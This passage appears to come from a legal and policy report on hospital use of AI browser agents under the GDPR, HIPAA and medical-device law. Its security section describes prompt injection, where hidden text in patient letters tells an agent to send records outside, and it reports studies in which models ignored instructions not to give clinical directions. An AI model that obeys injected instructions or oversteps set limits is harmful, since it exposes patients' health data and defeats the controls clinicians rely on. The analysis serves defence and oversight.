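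Business terms often address training explicitly. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms stated that it "may not train models on Customer Content", and OpenAI's business terms excluded training unless the customer agreed. Such terms can still leave other uses open. The AEPD lists security alongside retraining among the purposes for which a supplier might reuse data, and AI companies commonly keep prompts for a time to detect misuse. If the monitoring protects the hospital's service, it fits within a processor's duty to keep data secure. If it mainly protects the vendor's business, the vendor looks more like a controller for the data it keeps. The hospital should ask who can read the screens the vendor retains, and why.

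Agents also send patient data to other organisations. In one of the AEPD's examples, a health facility's agent sends an insurer details of a patient's treatment costs. Both organisations are controllers, just as they would be if a clerk had sent the details. The same applies when the clinic's agent submits a referral form to a separate hospital.

### A vendor that reuses patient data

A vendor that trains on the records, whether or not the contract allows it, is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It remains a processor for the bookings and summaries. As a controller it needs its own legal basis and, because these are health data, must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9. A hospital's permission to use patient data for care does not cover building a commercial product.

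The hospital's position depends on whether it agreed to the reuse. If the vendor secretly trained on the records in breach of the contract, the vendor alone decided on the reuse, and the hospital would have to answer for how carefully it chose and supervised the vendor. If the hospital accepted the reuse, perhaps in return for a lower price, *Fashion ID* suggests that it could be a joint controller for collecting the data and sending them to the vendor. It would probably not be a joint controller for the later training, over which it has no influence.

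The vendor might argue that it and the hospital are separate controllers, each with its own purpose. The hospital would still need a legal basis for disclosing patient data to the vendor. In January 2024 the Danish data protection authority decided that 53 municipalities had no legal basis for giving Google pupils' data to improve its products, and ordered them to bring their use of Google's school software into line with the law. A hospital would find it harder to justify the disclosure, because health data get more protection than most school data.

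According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on private messages extracted through agents and similar tools, but have now committed not to. The regulator also told them not to train on health data and other special categories unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and several companies made commitments on that too. The regulator's talks with the companies were about tools that people connect to their own accounts, so a hospital still has to secure its own terms.

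Training is also hard to undo. In October 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten large AI developers had changed their data practices or promised to. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, notes that the ICO considers removing a person's details from a trained model an open problem. A patient whose record was used in training may therefore be unable to exercise the right to erasure effectively.

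### A clinician's personal account

Suppose a doctor logs in to the record system and has a browser agent from their own consumer account prepare the afternoon's patient summaries. The hospital is probably still the controller, even though it never approved the tool, because the doctor is treating its patients and employees normally act for their employer under the GDPR. A doctor who used the agent to search the records for an ex-partner would be a controller for that search, because its purpose would be personal.

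*Jehovah's Witnesses* makes it harder for the hospital to deny that it is a controller. A head of department who encourages colleagues to try their own accounts is organising the practice, even without a written policy or access to what the agents collect. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian COVID-19 app (C-683/21), the CJEU held that a public health body could be the controller for an app it had commissioned but never formally acquired, unless it had expressly objected to the app's release and to the processing. A hospital that knows about personal accounts would therefore do better to prohibit them, or provide an approved agent, than to say nothing.

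Consumer terms protect patients less than a business contract does. They are written for people handling their own affairs. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms let it use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, and in August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats, which it would keep for up to five years if they agreed. The vendor is a controller for those uses. The hospital has no Article 28 contract with the vendor, so it cannot audit the vendor or instruct it to delete anything.

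Sending a patient's record to a company that has no right to receive it is likely to be a personal data breach. The hospital must report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the hospital must also tell the patients. Its IT department may struggle to find out what happened because the logs of the agent's steps are in the doctor's account.

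### A patient's own agent

Patients may also give an agent the login to their hospital's patient portal, for instance to collect results before a consultation. The GDPR does not apply to a patient who does this for purely personal reasons, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts household activities. A paid care worker who used an agent on a client's portal would not be exempt.

The household exemption does not protect the vendor, because under Recital 18 the GDPR still covers companies that provide the means for household activities. The vendor is probably a controller, at least for decisions about how long to keep the data and whether to reuse them. It could argue that it only follows the patient's instructions and so is a processor. But the rules on processors are written for a controller who signs an Article 28 contract and supervises the work, and a patient at home has no duty to do either.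 Treating the vendor as a controller means someone is accountable for the data.

The hospital remains the controller of the record and responsible for the portal's security, but the patient's agent does not work for the hospital. A hospital that only lets patients log in does not control what they do with their copies. If it built a connection for one vendor's agent and received usage statistics in return, it would be closer to the shop in *Fashion ID* and could be a joint controller for sending the data.

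The AEPD's February guide doesn't cover agents that people use at home. The regulator addressed them separately in October 2026, advising users to give an agent "keys, not blank cheques" (Hennis, 2026, *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*). For a patient portal, that could mean a login that shows results but cannot request medicines. A patient's record may also expose other people's information to the agent, such as a sister's cancer or a partner's infection. The Data Protection Commission raised a similar concern about people whose messages reach an agent because the recipient had connected one.

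### Does an agent that picks its own steps make its vendor a controller?

Browser agents, unlike ordinary software, raise an argument that the vendor is a controller because of what the software chooses to access. Suppose a hospital asks for a cardiology referral and the agent opens the patient's psychiatric notes. Nobody at the hospital selected those notes, yet the type of data is an essential means of processing, which a processor should not normally determine. According to the National Law Review, regulators may treat a processor that does so as a controller. The argument is that the vendor determined the means because it built the system that chose the notes.

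The weak step is treating the agent's choice as the vendor's. Under Article 4(7), the controller is the person or body that determines purposes and means, and an agent is neither a person nor a body. The hospital chose the agent, the task and the login that gave access to the psychiatric notes. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that deciding to deploy an agent which can choose its own steps is itself a decision about purposes and means, so the controller answers for what the agent does. The AEPD likewise analyses an agent as one of the means that a controller selects. Similarly, an outside typing service that opened the wrong letter by mistake would have made an error without acquiring a purpose of its own.

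This argument is convincing on the hospital's responsibility, but it does not by itself rule out the vendor as a controller, because two parties can be controllers at once. The enforcement cases that Reed and colleagues cite do not settle whether the vendor is one either. Italy's regulator acted against OpenAI over ChatGPT, and several regulators acted against Clearview AI for collecting facial images, but both companies ran their own services. In the Dutch case, the tax authority blamed a poorly understood model for discriminatory fraud checks, and the data protection authority rejected that defence. The case shows that an organisation answers for software it deploys, but not whether a vendor shares the responsibility.

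A better reason for treating the vendor as a processor is that it has no purpose of its own for processing the data. It earns a fee whichever notes the agent opens, and the EDPB does not regard payment for a service as a purpose that makes a supplier a joint controller. In the Facebook cases, by contrast, Facebook used the visitors' data for its own advertising business. On this view, an agent's freedom to choose its steps does not make its vendor a controller.

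A vendor's own decisions can make it a controller. A vendor that tells its agent to take extra screenshots for product research is a controller for those screenshots. A vendor that keeps a memory of patients' details and uses it to help other customers is probably a controller too. Retention and memory matter more than the choice of which screen to open, because the vendor often sets them for everyone and the hospital may not be able to change them. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, a response to the draft guidelines, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the EDPB to clarify how far technology providers influence purposes and means, especially where there is a clear imbalance of power. A clinic that accepts an agent on standard terms is a good example of that imbalance.

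Reed and colleagues would go further than current law by having regulation also recognise the developers and integrators that shape the risk, while keeping the user primarily responsible. They describe a supply chain in which only the developer knows the model's weaknesses and only the user knows its uses. The clinic has a similar problem, since the hospital cannot tell in advance which notes the agent will open, and the vendor does not know that the hospital has given the agent psychiatric records.

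Regulators are still working on this question. In its Tech Futures report of January 2026, the ICO listed the allocation of controller and processor responsibilities among the new risks of agentic AI, but said that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or deploy. The report is expressly not guidance, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. In October the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, described autonomy as "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO then called for evidence on agents, with a deadline of 20 November. One of the call's six themes is who counts as controller, and the answers will feed into a statutory code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

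The closest recent EU-level text is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation version that calls for case-by-case analysis of roles. It concerns the collection of training data, so it is of limited help with an agent in a clinic. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes from the Spanish guide that a provider deploying an agent for a business client needs a documented legal analysis of whether the provider is a controller, joint controller or processor. The clinic's vendor would need to analyse each function of its product separately, because its role in logging may differ from its role in booking.

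### Health data and accuracy

The controller's duties cover all eight of the clinic's tasks, including those that no device regulator would examine. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless a listed condition applies, and the CJEU interprets "health data" broadly. In 2024 it held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines from an online seller were health data even when the medicines needed no prescription (C-21/23), and an appointment at a cancer clinic reveals at least as much about a person's health.

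For the hospital's own use, the natural condition is Article 9(2)(h), which covers medical diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, on the basis of EU or national law or a contract with a health professional. Someone bound by professional secrecy must carry out the processing or take responsibility for it, so the hospital should ask whether the vendor's employees can open its sessions and what confidentiality duties bind them. The hospital also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which for public hospitals is usually their public task. In the UK, doctors' common-law duty of confidentiality also applies.

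None of this gives the vendor a legal condition for training on the records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that included an allowance for health data and other special categories that remain in AI systems despite efforts to remove them. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported simplifying the law but raised key concerns about the proposal, according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026). An allowance for leftover data would in any case poorly suit a vendor that set out to train on patient records.

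A controller must also limit processing to what the purpose requires. In the AEPD's example, an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. An agent that works through the screen tends to collect more data than it needs, since it receives whole pages even when it needs a single allergy. A dedicated interface such as FHIR can return only the allergy. A hospital without such an interface can give the agent a login that opens only the screens needed for the task.

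Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. If the agent copies another patient's history into a referral, the hospital has recorded inaccurate data about one patient and disclosed the other's data. It must correct the error under Article 16 and may have to report a breach. To find such errors, staff need to know which entries the agent made, so the agent should have its own login instead of using a receptionist's.

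Accuracy is harder to judge in a summary, because every sentence may be true while the summary leaves out an allergy. Since accuracy in law depends on what the data is used for, a patient could argue that the omission makes the summary inaccurate for planning treatment. The hospital would have a better answer if the clinician had the original record open at the same time.

The GDPR's accountability principle requires the hospital to be able to show that it complies, and an agent's mistake does not excuse it. Reed and colleagues think that the standard in practice is closer to "due diligence" than the GDPR's absolute wording suggests, because regulators tend to be more lenient with organisations that follow their guidance and have good controls. They also see a perverse incentive against monitoring carefully, since it produces evidence that a regulator can use against the organisation. But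 a hospital with no logs would have trouble proving that it had controlled the agent at all.

### Security and the "rule of 2"

Patient records contain text written by outsiders, such as letters, forms and messages from patients. Someone could hide an instruction in that text telling the agent to, for example, send the record to an outside address. The model receives the page together with the user's request and may follow the hidden instruction instead. This attack is called prompt injection, and Article 32's duty to provide appropriate security covers it just as it covers stolen passwords.

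The AEPD recommends a rule of thumb called the "rule of 2", which grew out of browser security. Without human supervision, an agent should never combine all three of these:

- It processes input that the organisation cannot trust.
- It can reach sensitive information.
- It takes actions automatically.

Tasks 1, 4, 5 and 8 in the clinic all take effect before anyone checks them. Task 8, renewing prescriptions, breaks the rule if the agent reads outside letters while doing it. Task 1, booking, also breaks it if the agent works from patients' emails with a login that opens the full record. Device law doesn't cover booking, but it is one of the riskier tasks here, and a simple fix is to restrict the booking login to the calendar. Task 4, coding, has the same weakness if the notes the agent codes from include outside letters, and the hospital could make the agent wait for a coder's approval.

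A clinician's approval makes task 7 comply with the rule only if the clinician can see what the agent is about to do. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum threshold focused on cybersecurity. An agent can comply with it and still misread a menu or open far more of the record than it needs.

### Impact assessments

Article 35 requires a controller to assess the impact of processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Large-scale processing of health data is one of its examples. A hospital would therefore almost certainly need an assessment before giving an agent access to thousands of records. Recital 91 indicates that a doctor practising alone does not process patients' data on a large scale, but the novelty of the technology could still make an assessment necessary.

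The AEPD looks at the processing rather than the agent itself. One agent may serve several activities, only some of which need an assessment, and a hospital should review any assessment it already has. For the clinic, one document covering "use of an AI agent" would be a poor choice, because booking and unreviewed prescribing carry quite different risks even though they share a login.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent chooses its own route, it is hard to specify beforehand which data it will process or for what purposes. This supports repeating the assessment as logs show what the agent opened, and giving the agent narrow instructions. The ICO warns against defining purposes too broadly to accommodate general-purpose agents. "Help the clinic with its work" would clearly be too broad, while "Book follow-up appointments from the discharge list" is specific enough for the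 hospital to assess.

As a processor, the vendor must help with the assessment by describing how the agent handles data and naming its subcontractors. With a consumer account, nobody has this duty to the hospital. The hospital must also tell patients about new recipients of their data, including the vendor, and update its internal record of processing activities. If the assessment finds a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, the hospital must consult the regulator before it starts using the agent.

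### Automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Drafting a summary involves no such decision. The AEPD considers an effect significant if, for instance, it could be prolonged or significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices. Renewing a blood thinner without review, or refusing to renew it, would surely qualify. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent.

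Article 22(4) makes task 8 particularly difficult in the EU. It allows a solely automated decision to rely on health data only with the patient's explicit consent, or for a substantial public interest under EU or national law. The healthcare condition in Article 9(2)(h), which supports the clinic's other processing, is not enough. Consent is hardly voluntary unless the patient can have a clinician decide instead. The hospital would also need safeguards, including a way to get a human to intervene. If a doctor has already authorised six monthly issues and the agent only requests the next one, the hospital can argue that the doctor made the decision.

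A click does not count as human involvement if it is a formality. European regulators' 2017 guidelines on automated decisions require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. A doctor who clicks through forty prepared renewals might not meet that standard, so the approval screen in task 7 matters under European data protection law as well as US device law.

The CJEU extended Article 22 of the GDPR in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay loans, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender might not have the information to explain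 the score.

Task 5 raises a similar problem. The agent ranks the results and the clinician makes every treatment decision, but a result at the bottom of the list may wait for days. If clinicians draw strongly on the order, a patient could argue that the ranking was the decision. The hospital's best reply is that a clinician eventually opens every result, so the ranking affects only when each one is read. That works for routine cholesterol tests, but much less well for a potassium level that needs treatment the same day. *SCHUFA* also involved two companies, whereas a hospital that ranks its own results holds all the information. A court could therefore limit the ruling to cases like the credit agency's.

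Where Article 22 applies, the patient is entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation of its reasoning need not reflect how it reached the answer, so asking the agent why it ranked a result low may not provide that information. A log of the records the agent opened and the instructions it received would be more reliable, although it still would not fully explain the ranking.

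The UK has loosened these rules, but not much for hospitals. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For most personal data, organisations can now take such decisions on more lawful bases, provided they inform people and let them contest the outcome. Significant, solely automated decisions that rely on health data are still restricted. The organisation needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision. The ICO plans to update its guidance on automated decisions, which should help clarify how much review counts as meaningful.

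### How HIPAA compares

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its federal health privacy law, HIPAA, assigns duties by type of organisation. Covered entities are health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data, and healthcare providers that send certain transactions electronically. Business associates are companies that handle identifiable health information for them. As in Europe, a contract's label does not settle a company's role. A vendor that receives patient records to do a hospital's work is a business associate even if no one has signed the required agreement. The vendor may use the information only as the agreement and HIPAA allow, which would normally rule out training its general models on identifiable records. A doctor who puts records into a personal account with no such agreement has probably caused the hospital to disclose them unlawfully. The US differs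 most from Europe when the agent is the patient's own. HIPAA generally does not apply to that agent's vendor, because it works for the patient and not for a covered entity, whereas in Europe the same vendor is probably a controller with duties under Article 9. Other US laws may still apply, including state privacy laws and the Federal Trade Commission's rule on reporting breaches of personal health records.

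## What the intended-purpose test leaves uncovered, and proposed remedies

Data protection law makes a hospital responsible for what an agent does with patient records, but it does not require anyone to show that the agent ranks blood results well. Device law requires such evidence only from a company that intends its product for a medical purpose. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), the MHRA judged chatbots such as ChatGPT unlikely to be devices as long as their developers offer them only for general purposes. A clinic that uses a general agent for clinical work therefore takes on risks that device law does not require any manufacturer to manage.

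### A capable agent with no medical claim

Suppose a clinic asks its agent to read a patient's notes and suggest a better blood pressure drug. In the EU, a company that sold software made for this task would need a notified body's certificate, but the vendor of a general agent that writes the same suggestion does not.

A vendor or hospital might try to close this gap by instructing the model not to give clinical directions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested such an instruction on the May 2024 versions of two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, describes the method. The researchers first told each model that FDA had not authorised it, and that it could support a health professional's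 judgement but not replace or direct it. In each of five specialties, they then asked for advice on preventive care, asked for help with an emergency such as sepsis or an opioid overdose, and finally pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. Five repetitions gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

Both models followed the rules in their final answers on preventive care, although in four responses Llama-3 began to give device-like advice before replacing it with a refusal. In the emergency scenarios, GPT-4 broke the rules in all 25 responses and Llama-3 in 52%. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke them in 80% of responses and Llama-3 in 36%. All the suggestions were clinically appropriate, so the experiment showed that the models failed to stay within their limits, not that they lacked medical knowledge.

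The sample is small, FDA's rules are strictest in emergencies, and both models are now several generations old. Newer models may follow such a prompt more reliably. But browser agents can also act, so a failure that produced only written advice in 2024 could now lead an agent to order a test. For a clinic, an instruction such as "do not recommend treatment" is a much weaker control than a login without access to the prescribing screen.

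Anyone can also turn a general model into something that looks like a medical product. OpenAI's GPT store lets users publish customised versions of ChatGPT. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 search of the store that found 1,055 health-related versions, with more than 360,000 conversations in total. Of these versions, 624 had a professional title such as "doctor", "nurse" or "psychologist" in the name or description. The paper found none of the 1,055 on the American, European or Australian lists of approved AI devices. One chatbot, named as a therapist and psychologist but labelled "non-medical therapy", accounted for about 55% of all conversations.

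Chu and colleagues worked from the chatbots' names and descriptions and did not test the quality of the advice. They also accept that many of the chatbots, such as those that only give general information, may need no approval. One chatbot, Doctor GPT, offers "potential diagnosis" in its description. That is a claim of medical purpose, so regulators can already act against its maker under existing law, though enforcing the law against hundreds of individuals is difficult. The clinic's agent presents a different problem, because a regulator that examined it would find no medical claim to act on.

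General tools are now common in medical practice. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* cites an American Medical Association report that the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026, though that includes scheduling and documentation tools. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* puts the 2026 figure at 72% and adds that much of this use involves consumer tools. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, by a group of British and Irish colorectal surgeons, calls public language models unsafe for direct care, partly because they are not regulated devices. That reason is a little circular, since a tool can be safe without a certificate. The taskforce's other reason, that the models invent information, is better.

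After an injury, a patient can sue under product liability rules, and the hospital answers for its own choices. These laws are usually said to fill the gap, but they don't make anyone test the agent first, and they protect the clinic less than the patient. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026) compared vendors' terms and found that OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, and Anthropic at $100 or six months' fees.

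### Updates that bring new abilities

In March, a clinic's agent lists a patient's last four kidney results. In June, after the vendor has replaced the model, the agent lists the results and adds that the patient should stop taking ibuprofen. The product pages have not changed, so the agent's intended purpose is the same.

Something similar can happen with actions. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 on HealthRex's healthcare tasks, and no medical claim had to change. An agent that used to get stuck on the ordering screen may start getting through it. That would remove a safeguard that nobody had designed or documented.

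The MHRA encountered this problem in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where it works with developers to find out how device rules apply to their AI products. *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (MHRA, 2026) reports from the sandbox's second phase that the behaviour of systems built on language models can shift significantly without any explicit design change.

Device manufacturers must control such changes. In the US, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* compares these plans with the EU and UK rules, which also expect manufacturers to assess and validate updates before making them. The vendor of a general-purpose agent has no such duty to hospitals, and may not even tell them which version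 they are using. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes in *One note in three* and could not get a version identifier for any of them, so they recorded capture dates instead.

Vendors can fairly reply that most updates make an agent better. Freezing a model for a year would leave its known faults, including security holes, unfixed. So a hospital gains more from being told about updates and retesting the agent than from a ban on updates. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that researchers record the vendor's version name and the exact dates of use, and keep transcripts or a set of representative outputs. A hospital could do the same and rerun fifty old cases whenever the vendor announces a new model, or every month if the vendor announces nothing.

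### Administrative steps that together steer care

Suppose a letter in the record mentions heart failure as one possible cause of a patient's breathlessness. The agent copies this into a referral form (task 2), and a later summary lists "possible heart failure" among the patient's problems (task 3). The next clinician sees it in two places and orders a heart scan. The agent only copied and summarised, but the two steps together affected the patient's care.

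Regulators are poorly placed to catch this because they assess each function separately, and a chain made up entirely of non-device functions contains no function that would prompt a review.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured one link of such a chain. Using records from 300 hospital admissions, they had one language model reword a passage in a note and then add a diagnosis that the record did not support, phrased as an open possibility. Other models read the whole record and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The main model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, included the planted diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

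The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as fact in at most 0.6% of cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but even a possible diagnosis can lead to tests. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged 14 of the planted diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of the 14 reached the later summary, and the clinician rated five of those seven as likely to cause unnecessary investigations or change the patient's management. The usual automatic scores for summary quality did not reflect the problem.

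In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues added AI-written summaries to the record until they made up half of it. The next model's summary then scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the record was padded with copied snippets of human notes. This drop is modest, about half the variation between two runs of the same model. Having a model rephrase the copied notes made no difference, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries and not from AI wording.

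The records predate AI scribes, and the inserted text is synthetic. The experiments used open-weight models that hospitals can run themselves, not the frontier models behind the best browser agents. They also covered only one round of writing and reading, while a real record may go through dozens. Errors might build up over those rounds, or a clinician might remove them in the second round.

Clinicians have long copied each other's mistakes from paper notes, and no one regards paper filing systems as medical devices. Mistakes now spread faster, and one model may write, code and summarise the same note, so the later steps no longer involve a fresh reader.

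### A clinician's review that nobody checks

British and US regulators give weight to a clinician who reads the output before it takes effect. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places responsibility for a document with whoever signs it. But nobody has to measure how many errors the signer catches. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether it is working.

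In 2026, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through their three scribes, producing 565 notes. AI reviewers proposed thousands of possible errors, and a strict panel of two models from different companies tried to refute each one. At least one verified failure remained in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes recorded a physical examination for telephone consultations. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 that they checked. However, the share of notes with a failure in a sample ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly the reviewers had to judge.

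*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects the best direct evidence on review, which comes from studies of planted errors. In one study, physicians reviewing AI drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as badly on omissions as on false statements. In another, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. The clinic's clinician, who reads a summary between appointments, will often not have the source open.

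Wrong suggestions can also make clinicians perform worse than they would alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with advice from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. The AI and its error rate were simulated, so these figures cannot be carried over to a working clinic, but the drop is worrying for task 5, where the agent's ranking is a suggestion about what matters.

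Other studies show that review can work. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the pilots in real hospitals, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the notes of doctors who received chatbot material were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, so there was no sign that doctors adopted the chatbot's content. Similar notes don't prove that the doctors would have noticed an error, though.

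These findings are consistent if what matters is how visible the error is. Speech recognition tends to produce words that make no sense in context, and a doctor who has just seen the patient will spot them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found the same pattern within one task. Drafts that clinicians chose to use had 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for drafts overall or unused drafts, so clinicians were filtering the drafts. But the errors left in the used drafts were more often subtle, such as a missed need to escalate. Tasks 3 and 5 in the clinic produce mostly subtle errors.

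Software is not yet a good substitute. The second Fox study tested eight AI checker designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. Making the checker list the facts first and then look for each one helped, but the two best methods still found only 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions.

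Asking the agent to explain itself also has limits. The US exclusion for decision support applies only if a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that language models fail this condition, because the explanation is also generated text and a real citation may not support the claim attached to it. That seems too sweeping for an agent that links to the original result, which a clinician can check directly.

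A hospital could test its own review process cheaply by planting known errors in copies of twenty old summaries, giving them to the clinicians who will use the agent, and counting how many errors they catch. If the clinicians catch only five, the hospital should not treat their signatures as its main safeguard.

### No duty to report incidents

If a certified results sorter ranks a dangerous potassium result too low and the patient is seriously harmed, its manufacturer has to report the incident to the regulator. The vendor of the clinic's agent does not have to report the same kind of incident. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* confirms that the surveillance duties in the 2002 Regulations apply only to devices.

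This matters most for rare errors. Suppose an agent drops an allergy from one summary in a thousand. A clinic that produces 200 summaries a month would see this about once every five months and might put it down to chance. Across a million summaries a month, the same fault would affect about a thousand patients each month. Only someone who collects reports from many clinics can see the pattern, and nobody is responsible for doing that for a general agent.

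The EU partly addresses this by requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But a clinic would first have to connect a late diagnosis with the agent, and the developer would have to hear of it. A broader reporting duty would need an agreed definition of an error, because the scribe audit's error counts changed so much with the standard used. Device law handles this problem by limiting reports to serious incidents, and a rule for other software could do the same.

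### The AI Airlock workshop

On 5 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop with people from industry, the NHS, universities and patient groups on the limits of an AI product's intended purpose. The PHG Foundation, which helped run it, led the drafting of the workshop report. The MHRA published the report with a notice that it is not the agency's policy.

One of the two products the workshop examined was TORTUS, an AI scribe that its maker had registered as a Class I device. The question was when its notes would become diagnostic support. Delegates noted that connecting it more deeply to record systems could make its errors more severe, which is equally true of a browser agent with a login. They also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians who see that the scribe is accurate may stop checking its notes and so miss the errors it does make.

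The second product, Nu, is an AI health coach that the digital healthcare provider Numan had positioned as a wellness tool. Numan planned to have it explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. The clinic's agent interprets individual data in task 5, and sometimes in task 3, without any such claim.

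Delegates felt that what a product does and the risks it poses should ultimately determine whether it is a device, and that a stated intention or a simple disclaimer should not be enough. They also thought that "You have this disease" pointed to a device and "You may have this disease" did not. This distinction is less convincing, because a developer could avoid device status by adding one word to every answer, and a frightened patient may not notice the difference. The MHRA's July guidance on scribes also treats a simple disclaimer as insufficient, but it keeps the manufacturer's intended purpose as the test.

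Delegates also identified a drawback of strict rules. If the maker of a regulated tool blocks every question outside its tested scope, users may turn to a general chatbot that answers everything. According to Chua and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that more than 230 million people a week already use ChatGPT for health and wellness questions. The workshop's answer was that unregulated models should stop giving medical advice, but the MHRA could hardly enforce that through device law while the models are not devices. Hospitals face a smaller version of the same problem, since a busy doctor may use a personal chatbot account if the approved agent refuses to summarise a record.

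One proposal was for makers of borderline products to publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how they stop it drifting into medical functions. The MHRA would not enforce these statements. A hospital could still ask for one before buying an agent, and it would learn something if the vendor refused to write down what the agent will not do.

### Judging products by what they do or how people will use them

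The reform proposals differ mainly in who would have the new duty and whether it would apply to vendors that make no medical claims.

| Proposal | Who would carry the duty | Would it reach the clinic's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by function | The vendor | Yes, and every other general agent |
| Judge by foreseeable use | The vendor | Yes, if clinical use is foreseeable |
| Wider enforcement discretion | Nobody | No, since it applies only to devices |
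| A separate, lighter category | The vendor | Only if the category ignores the vendor's claims |
| A voluntary route to approval | Vendors that opt in | No, unless the vendor applies |
| Licensing, as for clinicians | The developer and the hospital | Yes, if hospitals may not use unlicensed AI for the task |
| Oversight of all software used in care | The supplier or the hospital | Yes, if the hospital declares it |

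*If a therapy bot walks like a duck* argues that language models that provide therapy-like functions should be regulated as devices, and cites documented harms that include suicides. The argument is strong for therapy chatbots because they carry out the whole function themselves, in conversations their developers can study. A browser agent gets its clinical function from the clinic's instruction, so a regulator judging it by function would have to consider everything it could do, and treat an agent that mostly books flights as prescribing software.

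Weissman and colleagues suggest two ways to regulate without requiring a specific use. FDA could create an authorisation for "generalized" decision support, or it could assess the firm instead of each product. They concede that nobody knows the best way to test the safety and effectiveness of a product with such a broad purpose, and that approving a firm gives uncertain guarantees about its products.

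Foreseeable use is a narrower test, and product liability law already applies it after an injury. A vendor that shows hospital record systems in its demonstrations can foresee that clinics will use its agent on patient records. The test would reduce legal certainty, since a vendor would have to guess which uses a regulator will later call foreseeable. It would do less harm if it led to limited duties, such as asking for confirmation before an order or accepting incident reports, rather than full device status.

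### New routes to approval

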